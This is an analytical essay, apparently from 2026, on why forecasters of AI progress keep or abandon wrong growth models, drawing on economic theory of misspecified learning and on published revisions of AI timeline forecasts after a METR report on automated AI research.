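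It is much less clear how much of the money is invested because of forecasts of takeoff. Investors also respond to sales, and two events happening a few days apart doesn't show that one caused the other. If forecasts do attract a lot of investment, they create the optimist's problem on a larger scale. The money buys chips that speed up progress, and the faster progress looks like the predicted feedback from AI research even if AI contributed little to it.

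Deliberate delays have the opposite effect, and the link from belief to action is well documented in their case. After a security incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused part of its development over safety before, and that its policy required a pause once a model reached the critical level.

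How fast people expect AI to progress also influences whether they want more delays. In a July letter, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, and claimed that the companies were close to automating that research fully (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, traces much of the disagreement about pacing to how fast people expect progress to be without it.

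If such delays became long, a correct forecast of takeoff could keep itself from coming true, and sceptics might take the slower trend as proof of diminishing returns. The delays so far are too short to have this effect. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a two-week delay is about a tenth of a doubling, while METR's time horizon estimates have typically been uncertain by a whole doubling in each direction. A delay would have to last about four months to shift the trend by a whole doubling.

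### Can rivals and public data break the loop?

The main objection to the model is that a developer can also learn from its rivals. If the managers at 0.2 can see a rival at 0.845, they learn what happens beyond the threshold without running the experiment themselves. Suppose half their data now come from the rival. Their best-fit θ jumps from 0.2 to 0.81, because results at a large share carry much more weight in the estimate. They would then invest heavily themselves, and their own results would lead them to keep doing so.

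Real developers differ in what they try. Epoch AI notes that companies with little computing power have a reason to gamble on unusual ideas that might save a lot of it, while richer ones may prefer proven methods because a failed run costs them more. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists several new companies that are betting on self-improvement, including Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. With so many companies investing in automated research, the whole industry can hardly be stuck in the low equilibrium, but a single cautious company or a government that relied on old measurements might be.

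But the managers have to see the rival's investment as well as its progress. If they see only the progress, they can attribute it to more chips or better staff and keep their estimate of 0.2. Public data are much better on progress than on investment. Anyone can use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which covers many developers, to check whether AI is improving quickly, but not to find out what share of the improvement came from automated research.

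Information about investment is incomplete. Anthropic has reported that in August 2026 AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI has published its figure for agent workdays, but the two figures can't be compared directly. According to Chan and colleagues, estimating the returns to research requires knowing how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Most of this information exists only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it. METR did gain access to one company, but readers can't see most of METR's best evidence. As an ordinary user, Conitzer could do little more than ask an AI to build a small language model. It did so smoothly, but he couldn't tell from this whether AI could design a successor better than itself.

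Rivals' results therefore correct pessimists more than optimists. One visible success shows that automation can work, but if ten companies all add chips and AI researchers at the same time, their ten records share the same ambiguity. The companies' choices also aren't independent experiments. Some people at an event Conitzer attended described the decision to start self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company goes ahead although all would be better off if none did. Others rejected that description. If it is accurate, a company might invest heavily because it expects its rivals to do so, even if it doesn't expect high returns.

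Better evidence could come from changes that a developer makes for reasons unrelated to its beliefs about what drives progress. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system for security reasons, which sharply reduced the computing power it used for reinforcement learning. Comparing research output before and after could help separate the effect of computing power from that of researchers' labour, although the comparison would be messy because many researchers spent those weeks adapting their work to the new restrictions.

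## What makes a learner give up a wrong model?

In the theory, the managers who invest 0.2 cannot doubt their model. Many people find this implausible. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2018) describes a common critique of work on mistaken beliefs, which is that people should recognise their error once they see things they thought unlikely. Esponda and Pouzo concede that in many settings people know their models are only approximations.

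The critique applies to some mistaken learners more than others. The managers' forecasts come true, so they see no unlikely results. But the monopolist could notice how little she sells at the high price, and a forecaster who fits a straight line to a bending trend could look at where her line misses the data.

### Switching to a rival that fits better

The learner in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) uses one model at a time but compares it with a rival. After each observation, she calculates the likelihood of all her observations so far under each model, averaged over the model's parameter values using her prior as weights. The *Bayes factor* is the rival's likelihood divided by her own model's. She switches to the rival when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1, and switches back if it falls below 1/α. The statisticians Kass and Raftery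 recommend 20 as the threshold for strong evidence. Between switches she behaves like a committed learner, and she never runs an experiment just to find out which model is better.

A full Bayesian would give each model a probability and average their predictions. Ba doubts that people can do this for every theory they might come across, especially when the theories contradict each other.

If the learner can't influence her data, a threshold only delays the switch. The forecaster who fits a straight line to an accelerating trend would give up the line after about 5.8 years if her rival model were the true curve and her threshold were 20. The monopolist would switch sooner. If the noise in her sales has a standard deviation of one unit, the log-odds against her line grow by about 0.52 per period at her long-run mix of prices, so the odds pass 20 to 1 in about six periods.

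Learners who produce their own data may never switch models. In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2, which costs him a(a + 0.5). His sales are (a + talent) × demand, plus noise. His talent is 1 and demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. He is certain of a wrong value for his talent, and he estimates demand from his sales.

| Talent he believes in | Effort | Demand that would explain his sales | Best effort at that demand |
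|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An artist who underrates himself keeps moving between efforts of 1 and 2, and no single level of demand explains his sales at both. A rival model with the right talent fits better and better, so he eventually adopts it, however high his threshold for switching. An artist who overrates himself ends up making no effort, expecting sales of 2 and getting 2. The correct model also predicts 2, so it may never fit enough better than his own to pass his threshold. He earns 2 per period when he could earn 2.5.

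Ba proved that this is the general pattern. With a suitable prior, a model can persist against every possible rival, including the truth, exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a committed learner has some chance of never leaving. If a model has no such equilibrium, some almost identical rival will replace it. One can build that rival by moving each of the model's predictions slightly towards the truth, which lowers the KL divergence unless the predictions were already right.

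The threshold α affects how confident the learner must be at the start. Under some technical conditions, her prior must give a total weight of at least 1/α to the parameter values that support such equilibria, or some rival will displace her model. If the threshold is 20, that weight is 5%. Suppose the managers consider a short list of values for θ, give 0.2 a prior probability of at least 5% and never invest more than 0.3. At those levels of investment, θ = 0.2 and the truth make the same predictions. The likelihood of the managers' model is an average over the values of θ, weighted by the prior, so it is always at least 5% of the truth's likelihood. The Bayes factor therefore never exceeds 20, and the managers keep their model even when they compare it with the true one.

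An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, has a result similar to the hot stove effect: extreme pessimism about the stock market is more likely to persist than extreme optimism.

Considering more rivals can also do harm. The same version shows that with no limit on the number of rivals, a learner may abandon even the true model, because some rival will happen to fit the noise. By the martingale bound applied earlier to the manager, the chance that the evidence ever favors a given false rival over the true model by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20. With eight false rivals, the bound on the chance that at least one reaches that threshold is 40%, and the learner would need a threshold of 160 to 1 to bring it back to 5%. A forecaster who tries many curves on a short record should therefore demand more evidence before she switches.

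The opposite mistake is to consider only rival models of the same kind. A learner who would accept a different straight line but never a curve can keep a model that fits badly, as long as no other line fits better. Ba calls this taking small steps in restricted directions.

### Wider models that lead to worse decisions

People may also copy whichever model brings success, whether or not it fits the data. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a population in which each generation fits its models to the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better decisions spread. Occasionally, a few people widen the prevailing model by allowing more parameter values. If the population is in a self-confirming equilibrium, this changes nothing, because the prevailing model already fits the data perfectly. Otherwise, the wider model may fit better but lead to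 worse decisions.

In one example, a worker chooses an effort of 3, 4 or 5. The tax rate is about 17% on income up to 5.33 and about 92% on anything above that. After tax and the cost of effort, his average payoffs are 2.50, 2.80 and 2.60, so he should choose 4. If he assumes a single flat rate, he estimates it at 21% and chooses 5. Some workers then allow for a rate that rises smoothly with income. Their data come from incomes close to the jump, so they assume the whole schedule is as steep as it is there and cut their effort to 3. Their model is more flexible, but their average payoff is lower than that of workers who assume a flat rate, so the flat-rate model survives.

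Whether widening a model helps can depend on how often people take each action. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's version of the monopolist's problem, sellers who charge the low price more than about 97% of the time are mainly surprised by how much they sell. A seller who slightly widens her model then raises her estimate of demand and moves to the high price, which is worse. If sellers charge the high price more often, they are mainly surprised by how strongly buyers react to it, and the wider model leads her to the low price, which is right. People whose wider model fails can still help others, because they try different actions and everyone sees the results.

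A forecaster can also widen her model too early. Suppose the straight-line forecaster has four years of data, with four AI models a year. Her forecast for two years ahead will be about 1.5 doublings too low. Estimating the curvature as well removes this bias, but her uncertainty about the curvature adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings, so on average she gains nothing. With six years of data, the straight-line forecast for two years ahead will be 2.2 doublings too low, while the error added by estimating the curvature is only about 0.8. Estimating the curvature is then the better method, but anyone who had compared the two on their early forecasts could easily have discarded it.

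A wrong belief can be an advantage in competition. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both understand this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm believes that its rival's output doesn't affect the price, and that the price is 6 minus half its own output. It produces 6. The other firm knows this and does best by producing 3. The price is then 3, as the mistaken firm expected, and the mistaken firm earns 18 while its better-informed rival earns 9.

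*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) calls this kind of error an illusion of control. It works like a binding promise to produce more, and a well-informed opponent has to adapt to it. If both firms in the example held the belief, they would produce a total of 12 and earn nothing, so the belief is profitable only while it is rare. He and Libgober show that other wrong models do badly when rare but well when common, because people who share the model generate data that lead them to more profitable beliefs.

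An AI developer that overestimated automation could gain from its error if its heavy spending made rivals hold back. Outside forecasters aren't in this kind of strategic competition, but if they win readers or funding for reasons other than accuracy, the most successful forecasting model may not be the one that fits the data best.

### Data that a learner throws away

Ba's learner remembers everything she has seen. Gagnon-Bartsch and his co-authors assume instead that people ignore or discard whatever their model implies is unimportant. In a later version of their paper, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) ask which errors can survive this way. Some errors don't, because even the data that people consider relevant are implausible under their model, so people discover the error by accident. The analysis covers psychological biases, such as failing to foresee one's own impatience,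 and false beliefs about what customers want.

Fudenberg and Lanzani point out that actions don't affect outcomes in their setting. The evidence against the model is therefore always available, and the error lasts because nobody looks at it.

The straight-line forecaster shows how reasonable this can seem. If her model were right and she knew the scatter, the fitted level and slope would contain everything in the old scores that could help her forecast. Any pattern in how the scores fell around the line, such as lying above it at both ends of the record and below it in the middle, would be chance. By her reasoning, she loses nothing if she keeps only the two fitted numbers, but she then discards that pattern, which is the evidence that the trend bends.

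Public datasets protect forecasters from this loss, since anyone can go back to the old scores, but they don't help with data that nobody collected. A developer that is sure that chips are its bottleneck may never record how its researchers spend their time, and nobody can reconstruct that information later.

### Testing a model that has no rival

A Bayes factor only compares models with each other. The learner who considered four values for her coin was 99.9% sure of 0.6 after fifty heads in a hundred flips. She could test 0.6 on its own by calculating how often such a coin gives fifty heads or fewer in a hundred flips, which is 2.7% of the time. For 250 heads or fewer in 500 flips, the figure is a few in a million, so she could reject 0.6 without having thought of 0.5.

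In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa built a theory of learning around such tests in *Learning and Model Validation* (2015). As Ba summarises it, their learner always compares her model's predictions with what happens, and which models dominate in the long run depends on how quickly learning converges to a self-confirming equilibrium. Cho and Kasa's learner would give up a model that made the data very unlikely, whereas Ba's might keep it if the rival model made them just as unlikely. Neither learner would catch the managers' error, because the managers' predictions are right wherever they have data.

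Statisticians often use a *predictive check*. They simulate many datasets from the fitted model, choose some feature of the data, and see whether the real dataset would be unusual among the simulated ones. The choice of feature matters. A least-squares line always matches the average score, so checking the average can never reveal that the line is wrong, but checking the curvature can. After four years of the accelerating trend, the estimated curvature would typically be only about one standard error from zero, which is consistent with a straight trend. After six years it would be 2.6 standard errors from zero, and a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the trend were straight.

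A failed check shows that something is wrong but not what to use instead. In much of the literature on using wrong models, according to Armstrong (2025) in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, the next step is to expand the model until one can defend it as correct and then apply standard methods. Merely choosing among the existing candidates is risky. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) warn in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* that standard selection methods are not robust if every candidate is wrong, because they don't measure the uncertainty about how well each one approximates the truth.

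A learner can also keep the wrong model but trust it less. Nachman and Thaler (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*, propose this for confidence intervals in physics. They divide the usual likelihood-ratio statistic by a measure of how badly the best version of the model fits. The measure stays near 1 if the model is right, and a larger value widens the interval. The straight-line forecaster would report a wider interval for her slope, but she still wouldn't forecast a bend.

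### Acting on a suspicion

Someone can also suspect that all her models are wrong and take precautions. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, points out that learners who switch between models usually trust whichever ones they are using at the time. The person in Lanzani's theory does not. For each of her models q, she gives an action the score

min over p of [ expected payoff under p + (1/λ) · KL(p‖q) ]

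where p can be any distribution of results. She then averages the scores over her models, weighted by her current beliefs. In effect, she imagines an opponent who can replace q with something worse but pays a price for moving far from it. The number λ measures her concern. If it is close to zero, the price is prohibitive and she acts like an ordinary Bayesian. If it is very large, she plans for the worst case.

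When payoffs follow a normal distribution, the score equals the expected payoff minus λ/2 times the variance. Lanzani applies the theory to a worker who mistakes a rising tax rate for a constant one. Low effort would give her an average payoff of 0.75, and high effort 0.60. She works hard, pays half her income in tax and assumes the rate would be the same if she worked less, so she expects only 0.50 from low effort. She also believes the rate varies randomly, so in her model the payoff has a variance of 2 at low effort and 8 at high effort. Her scores are therefore 0.50 − λ and 0.60 − 4λ. Once λ exceeds about 0.03, she correctly chooses low effort, although her model of the tax is still wrong.

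Her concern depends on her experience. In the version Lanzani recommends, λ is proportional to how much better, per observation, the best of a much less restricted set of models could have fitted the record than the best of her own. Lanzani proved that this rule can keep her average payoff close to what she could guarantee whatever happened, and that it lowers her payoff very little if one of her models is nearly right. People who attribute too many of their misses to chance settle, if they settle at all, on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, while those who overreact to misses end up planning for the worst case.

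Behaviour can also cycle. A central bank follows a cautious policy, and its models explain the results well. It becomes less concerned that the models are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank returns to caution.

Governments that rely on forecasts of AI progress could use the same approach. If straight-line forecasts kept turning out too low, a government could start preparing earlier than the forecasts implied, before anyone had agreed on a better curve. But the hedge has to suit the decision. In Lanzani's theory, concern about misspecification makes some biases worse, including the neglect of correlations.

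### What experiments on people have found

*Base-rate neglect* is the tendency to judge how likely something is from a piece of evidence while ignoring how common it is. Suppose 10% of projects succeed, and a test correctly identifies 80% of successes and 80% of failures. Of every 100 projects, 8 successes and 18 failures pass the test, so a project that passes has a 31% chance of success. Someone who neglects the base rate says 80%. With enough feedback, she could instead count how many of the projects that pass succeed.

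Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel studied whether people correct this error when they get feedback over a long period. Fudenberg and Lanzani report that people with a wrong model made small adjustments when they saw evidence it didn't explain, but typically did not come to consider the correct model. These people also used the results of one action to predict the results of others, which is the mistake the workers with the smooth tax schedule made.

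The straight-line forecaster makes small adjustments of this kind when she raises her slope by 0.1 every year. Real forecasters have an advantage over participants in an experiment, since their critics will suggest rival models. But they get much less feedback. Someone who forecasts two years ahead can check only five forecasts in a decade if the periods don't overlap.

Research on taxes suggests that people don't fully act on their wrong models. Lanzani reports that Rees-Jones and Taubinsky rewarded people for stating their beliefs accurately and found that about 40% had beliefs consistent with treating the tax schedule as a flat rate. But 20% fewer people acted on that simplification. Lanzani's theory predicts such a gap, because people should rely less on a model that explains their tax bills badly. The gap doesn't prove that they doubted their model, since people may fail to act on a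 belief for many other reasons. Still, it is a reason to look at how forecasters use their money and time, as well as at the dates they publish.

Psychologists have also found that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. One way to make this mistake is to keep adding the latest increase. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, this gives 24 instead of 32 for the next number, and 56 instead of 512 five steps ahead. Of these findings, this one probably applies least to AI forecasters, who plot their data on logarithmic scales, where exponential growth is a straight line. They can still make a similar mistake by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart when the real trend bends upwards.

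### When a forecaster would drop a wrong growth curve

A forecaster would drop a wrong growth curve if she was also considering a rival curve, the data fitted the rival better and she paid attention to those data. The table shows how much each condition matters for the straight-line forecaster. It gives the year in which the expected evidence becomes strong enough for her to act, assuming four AI models a year and scatter of half a doubling.

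| What she does | When she drops the straight line |
|---|---|
| Compares it with the true curve, threshold of 20 | Year 5.8 |
| Compares it with the true curve, threshold of 1,000 | Year 6.9 |
| Compares it with many curves, of which the true one has 1% of the prior and the rest fit badly, threshold of 20 | Year 7.0 |
| Has no rival but checks for curvature at the 5% level | Rejects it in year 5.3, with nothing to replace it |
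| Compares it with the true curve, using only the last four years of data | Never, since the expected odds stay at 1.6 to 1 |
| Compares it only with other straight lines | Never |

Raising the threshold fiftyfold delays the learner in giving up a straight line by about a year, because the evidence against it accumulates faster and faster. If she ignores the right curve or the old data, she may never be able to discover that her model is wrong.

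A forecaster who expects a plateau while growth is exponential can't learn much from how well her curve fits, because an S-curve whose midpoint is still eight months away fits almost as well as an exponential. Her model loses support mainly as the dates she predicted for the midpoint pass. Suppose her prior gave the midpoint a one-third chance of arriving each year, if it hadn't already. After t years without a plateau, only (2/3)^t of that prior is left on dates that are still possible, so the Bayes factor in favour of exponential growth is about 1.5^t, which passes 20 after about 7.4 years. If her prior instead gave a chance of 1/(1+t) that the midpoint was more than t years away, reaching 20 would take 19 years. If she never wrote down a prior and simply refitted her curve each year, the missed dates would never count against her model.

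The forecaster who always sees a singularity 2.4 years away already has a rival model and the data to test it. He only needs to check his old forecasts. If he did so after a year, two misses of the size he would find would give expected odds of a little over 20 to 1 in favour of exponential growth.

Better records would not lead the managers at a share of 0.2 to give up their wrong model, because the true model fits their data no better. They would first need to see results from a share above 0.3.

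## Have AI forecasters changed their numbers or their models?

When forecasters publish their estimates and later revise them, we can compare the revisions with the theory. A revision can take three forms. The forecaster may change a number and keep her model, as the straight-line forecaster does each time she raises her slope. If she uses several models, she may change how much weight she gives each one. Or she may replace her model. A committed forecaster can only change numbers within her model. But a forecaster who replaces her model hasn't necessarily changed her mind about growth, because she can build the same assumption into the new one.

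### Five forecasts by one team

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed public record. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave the event an even chance, were somewhat later. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team worked on the scenario.

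The team has since changed its milestone twice, which makes the dates harder to compare. In 2025 Eli Lifland forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. The next milestone was the slightly less demanding *Automated Coder*, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The latest is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

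| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New parameters |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more measures, with weights |
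| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Several simple extrapolations, and the old model filtered |

The dates moved later in December 2025 and earlier in each revision after that. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year was close to the one they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

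The time-horizon forecast was either about right or too fast, depending on which of the team's curves one used. AI systems were improving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) mostly changed parameters. METR's new task suite and results from newer AI systems led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens ten doublings by 15 months. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On an exponential trend, that removes 1.6 doublings and takes off about another six months. The second change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which METR's trend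 doesn't measure.

### More measures, chosen by the same people

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Partly for this reason, they supplemented the time horizon with two other measures, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. Each of them then chose weights for the three methods.

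The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and an Automated Coder's uplift at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

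Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three himself. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed its existing views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if three people had each used one method independently.

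In a discussion on *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, one of the forecasters behind the original timelines model said it had given equal weight to exponential and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. After further thought, he was considering giving more weight to the faster curve, though he didn't believe the data distinguished much between the two. Applying Bayes' rule to the data could not have produced such a change in weights.

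Team members also adjust for faults they can't identify in their models, which a committed forecaster would see no reason to do. In 2025 Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he cut this to 60%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns.

Such adjustments can also be wrong. In August, Lifland still thought his forecast of 2030 looked better than the model's date. Three months later, he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027, which implies that both dates were too late and that the model's was closer.

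### A result with a probability below 4%

METR's assessment of Anthropic revealed the team's clearest failed prediction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4%. In February the team had described AI's help to researchers as behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but it now put the speed-up five months ahead.

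In response, the team made several simple extrapolations, most of which don't include any further feedback from automation. One extends the recent rise in AI systems' *research taste* (their skill in deciding what to try) and gives July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Another extends the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report and gives mid-2028.

It also kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. Finally, it looked for the fault in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

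Berk's theorem is a reason for caution about the second method. Filtering on an unlikely result keeps only the few simulations that come closest to it, whether or not they model the cause correctly. If part of the speed-up came from something missing from the model, such as extra computing power for experiments, the remaining simulations count that part as an effect of AI and project it into the future.

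The forecast moved later when the team also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the simulations that passed this stricter filter had slower growth. The team didn't adopt February 2027 as its overall forecast, and it gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The forecasters kept the assumption that AI research feeds back into itself, which was reasonable because the model had predicted too little speed-up. A forecaster who expected no feedback should have given this result an even lower probability. The failure is evidence against the model's timing and perhaps its structure, but it is not evidence for slower growth unless METR was wrong about what caused the speed-up.

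### Cotra's line and its replacement

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 looked too low within weeks. In January the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She had extended the long-run trend and raised the result slightly because growth might recently have sped up. After METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, she guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. That guess implied a doubling every 2.8 months or faster in 2026, compared with every 5.3 months under her January median.

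She also began to question the measure. Teams can divide a month-long software project into shorter tasks, so AI agents that reliably handled tasks of about 80 hours might be able to work on projects of almost any size. A horizon based on one person working alone could then rise faster than any exponential. She doubted that dividing projects this way would fully work, but she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled out the automation of AI research within the year.

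By November, Cotra was basing her calculations on the feedback between better AI and faster research instead of extending a straight trend line. She described METR's findings as the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Of the forecasters here, she comes closest to replacing one growth assumption with another after a failed prediction. Feedback would explain why her straight-line forecast was too low, but so would a one-time increase in the trend's slope.

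An earlier model of hers had also been too slow, for a different reason. According to Alexander's retrospective, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she had assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a factor of 3.7 and a factor of 243. She had based her estimate mainly on one paper about progress on a single image-recognition task. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become, so most of the error came from this one parameter.

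### Forecasters who expect limits

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also considered normal technologies despite their transformative effects, and rejected the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took self-improving AI seriously. They also called AI transformative, but the 2025 essay had already allowed for that, so this wasn't a retreat. They kept their main assumption, that people and organisations will limit the pace of change.

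METR's finding could hardly have refuted this assumption, which concerns what happens after AI becomes capable. Testing it would require observing how quickly hospitals, courts and companies change. Kapoor and colleagues have also claimed that, in research, AI does much worse on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers. In the group's first evaluation, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, and the group plans to repeat the evaluation regularly with better models. If reviewers began to accept such papers, that would count against the claim, and it would then be fair to ask what Kapoor and colleagues had changed in response.

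Economists who expect severe bottlenecks made a prediction that is easier to refute. They predicted that progress would hardly speed up if research labour grew faster but computing power didn't. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's doubling rules this out, because AI accelerated labour while computing power kept growing at the same rate. But he always thought a later bottleneck in computing power was more plausible, and he says the evidence doesn't rule that out.

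Davidson therefore separates two conclusions that others often combine. He now strongly expects AI to automate its own research sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The link from better AI to more research labour now looks much stronger to him than it did. He has changed his view of the link from labour to total research effort less, because of the possible bottleneck. His revision is careful, but if the bottleneck is always predicted to come a little later, the prediction would be as hard to refute as one of a plateau that keeps being postponed.

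In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the premise of Davidson's test. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. He calculates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no more help from AI. The severe-bottleneck view could therefore still be correct after a doubling.

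Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before, so he changed his mind in the slower direction. In his earlier analysis he had assumed that AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast. He then worked out that such a company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up the best AI. (His figures are consistent with the value of extra staff growing with the square root of their number, since seven times the speed would then be worth about 50 times the people.)

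When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. That figure can't replace an estimate for Anthropic, because it measures the advantage over an older AI rather than over no AI, and the researchers work at a different company.

In Tadepalli's calculation, speed-ups like that mean AI's help makes overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying this by his 1.24 for experiment compute gives about 1.4, which is inside the range that wouldn't have surprised METR but well below its central estimate of 2. Tadepalli thinks AI contributed more than this calculation implies. He revises the weight he gives to two causes but leaves open how strongly progress will feed back on itself.

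The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved the other way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that AI systems lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. He still thinks so, but he has given up the conclusion many people drew from that view and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Which way the errors run

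A persistent fault in a model should produce errors in the same direction, like the straight-line forecaster's upward revisions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found such a pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated the pace, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

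Todd's case shows why the direction of a forecaster's error isn't enough to tell whether the numbers or the model was wrong. In March 2025 he predicted that four sources of progress would all continue through 2028, and so far they have, but the numbers he attached to them were too low. An exponential with too low a growth rate and an exponential fitted to data whose growth rate is rising both produce forecasts that are too slow, and 18 months is too short to tell them apart.

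Whether AI progress exceeds or falls short of forecasts also depends on the period and the measure. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) reported that he had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by then. Progress had been about 50% faster than its historical rate but had not included any very large jumps. Forecasters in a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite expected AI to score 88% on a well-known coding test by the end of 2025, and it scored 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

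Kokotajlo's medians moved later twice and then earlier three times. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so his record is only weak evidence of a persistent fault. Anyone judging his record in December 2025 would have concluded that his model predicted progress that was too fast.

People may also revise too readily in one direction. Tadepalli calls the reactions to METR's findings suspiciously asymmetric. He notes that Google DeepMind has since caught up with its rivals on public models, which is hard to explain if AI's help with research decides who leads, but he acknowledges that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains, by contrast, that many people were only making updates they should have made months earlier. But he also thinks some overreacted,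 and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

This record covers only forecasters who chose to publish, and people are more likely to write about a forecast when it has changed. Someone who has held the same view since 2023 and ignored every new chart may be missing from it. The forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast uplift was growing, Cotra thanked all three for their help with her November essay, and Tadepalli used Greenblatt's model. Several of them revised their forecasts within three weeks of the same report, so their revisions are not independent findings.

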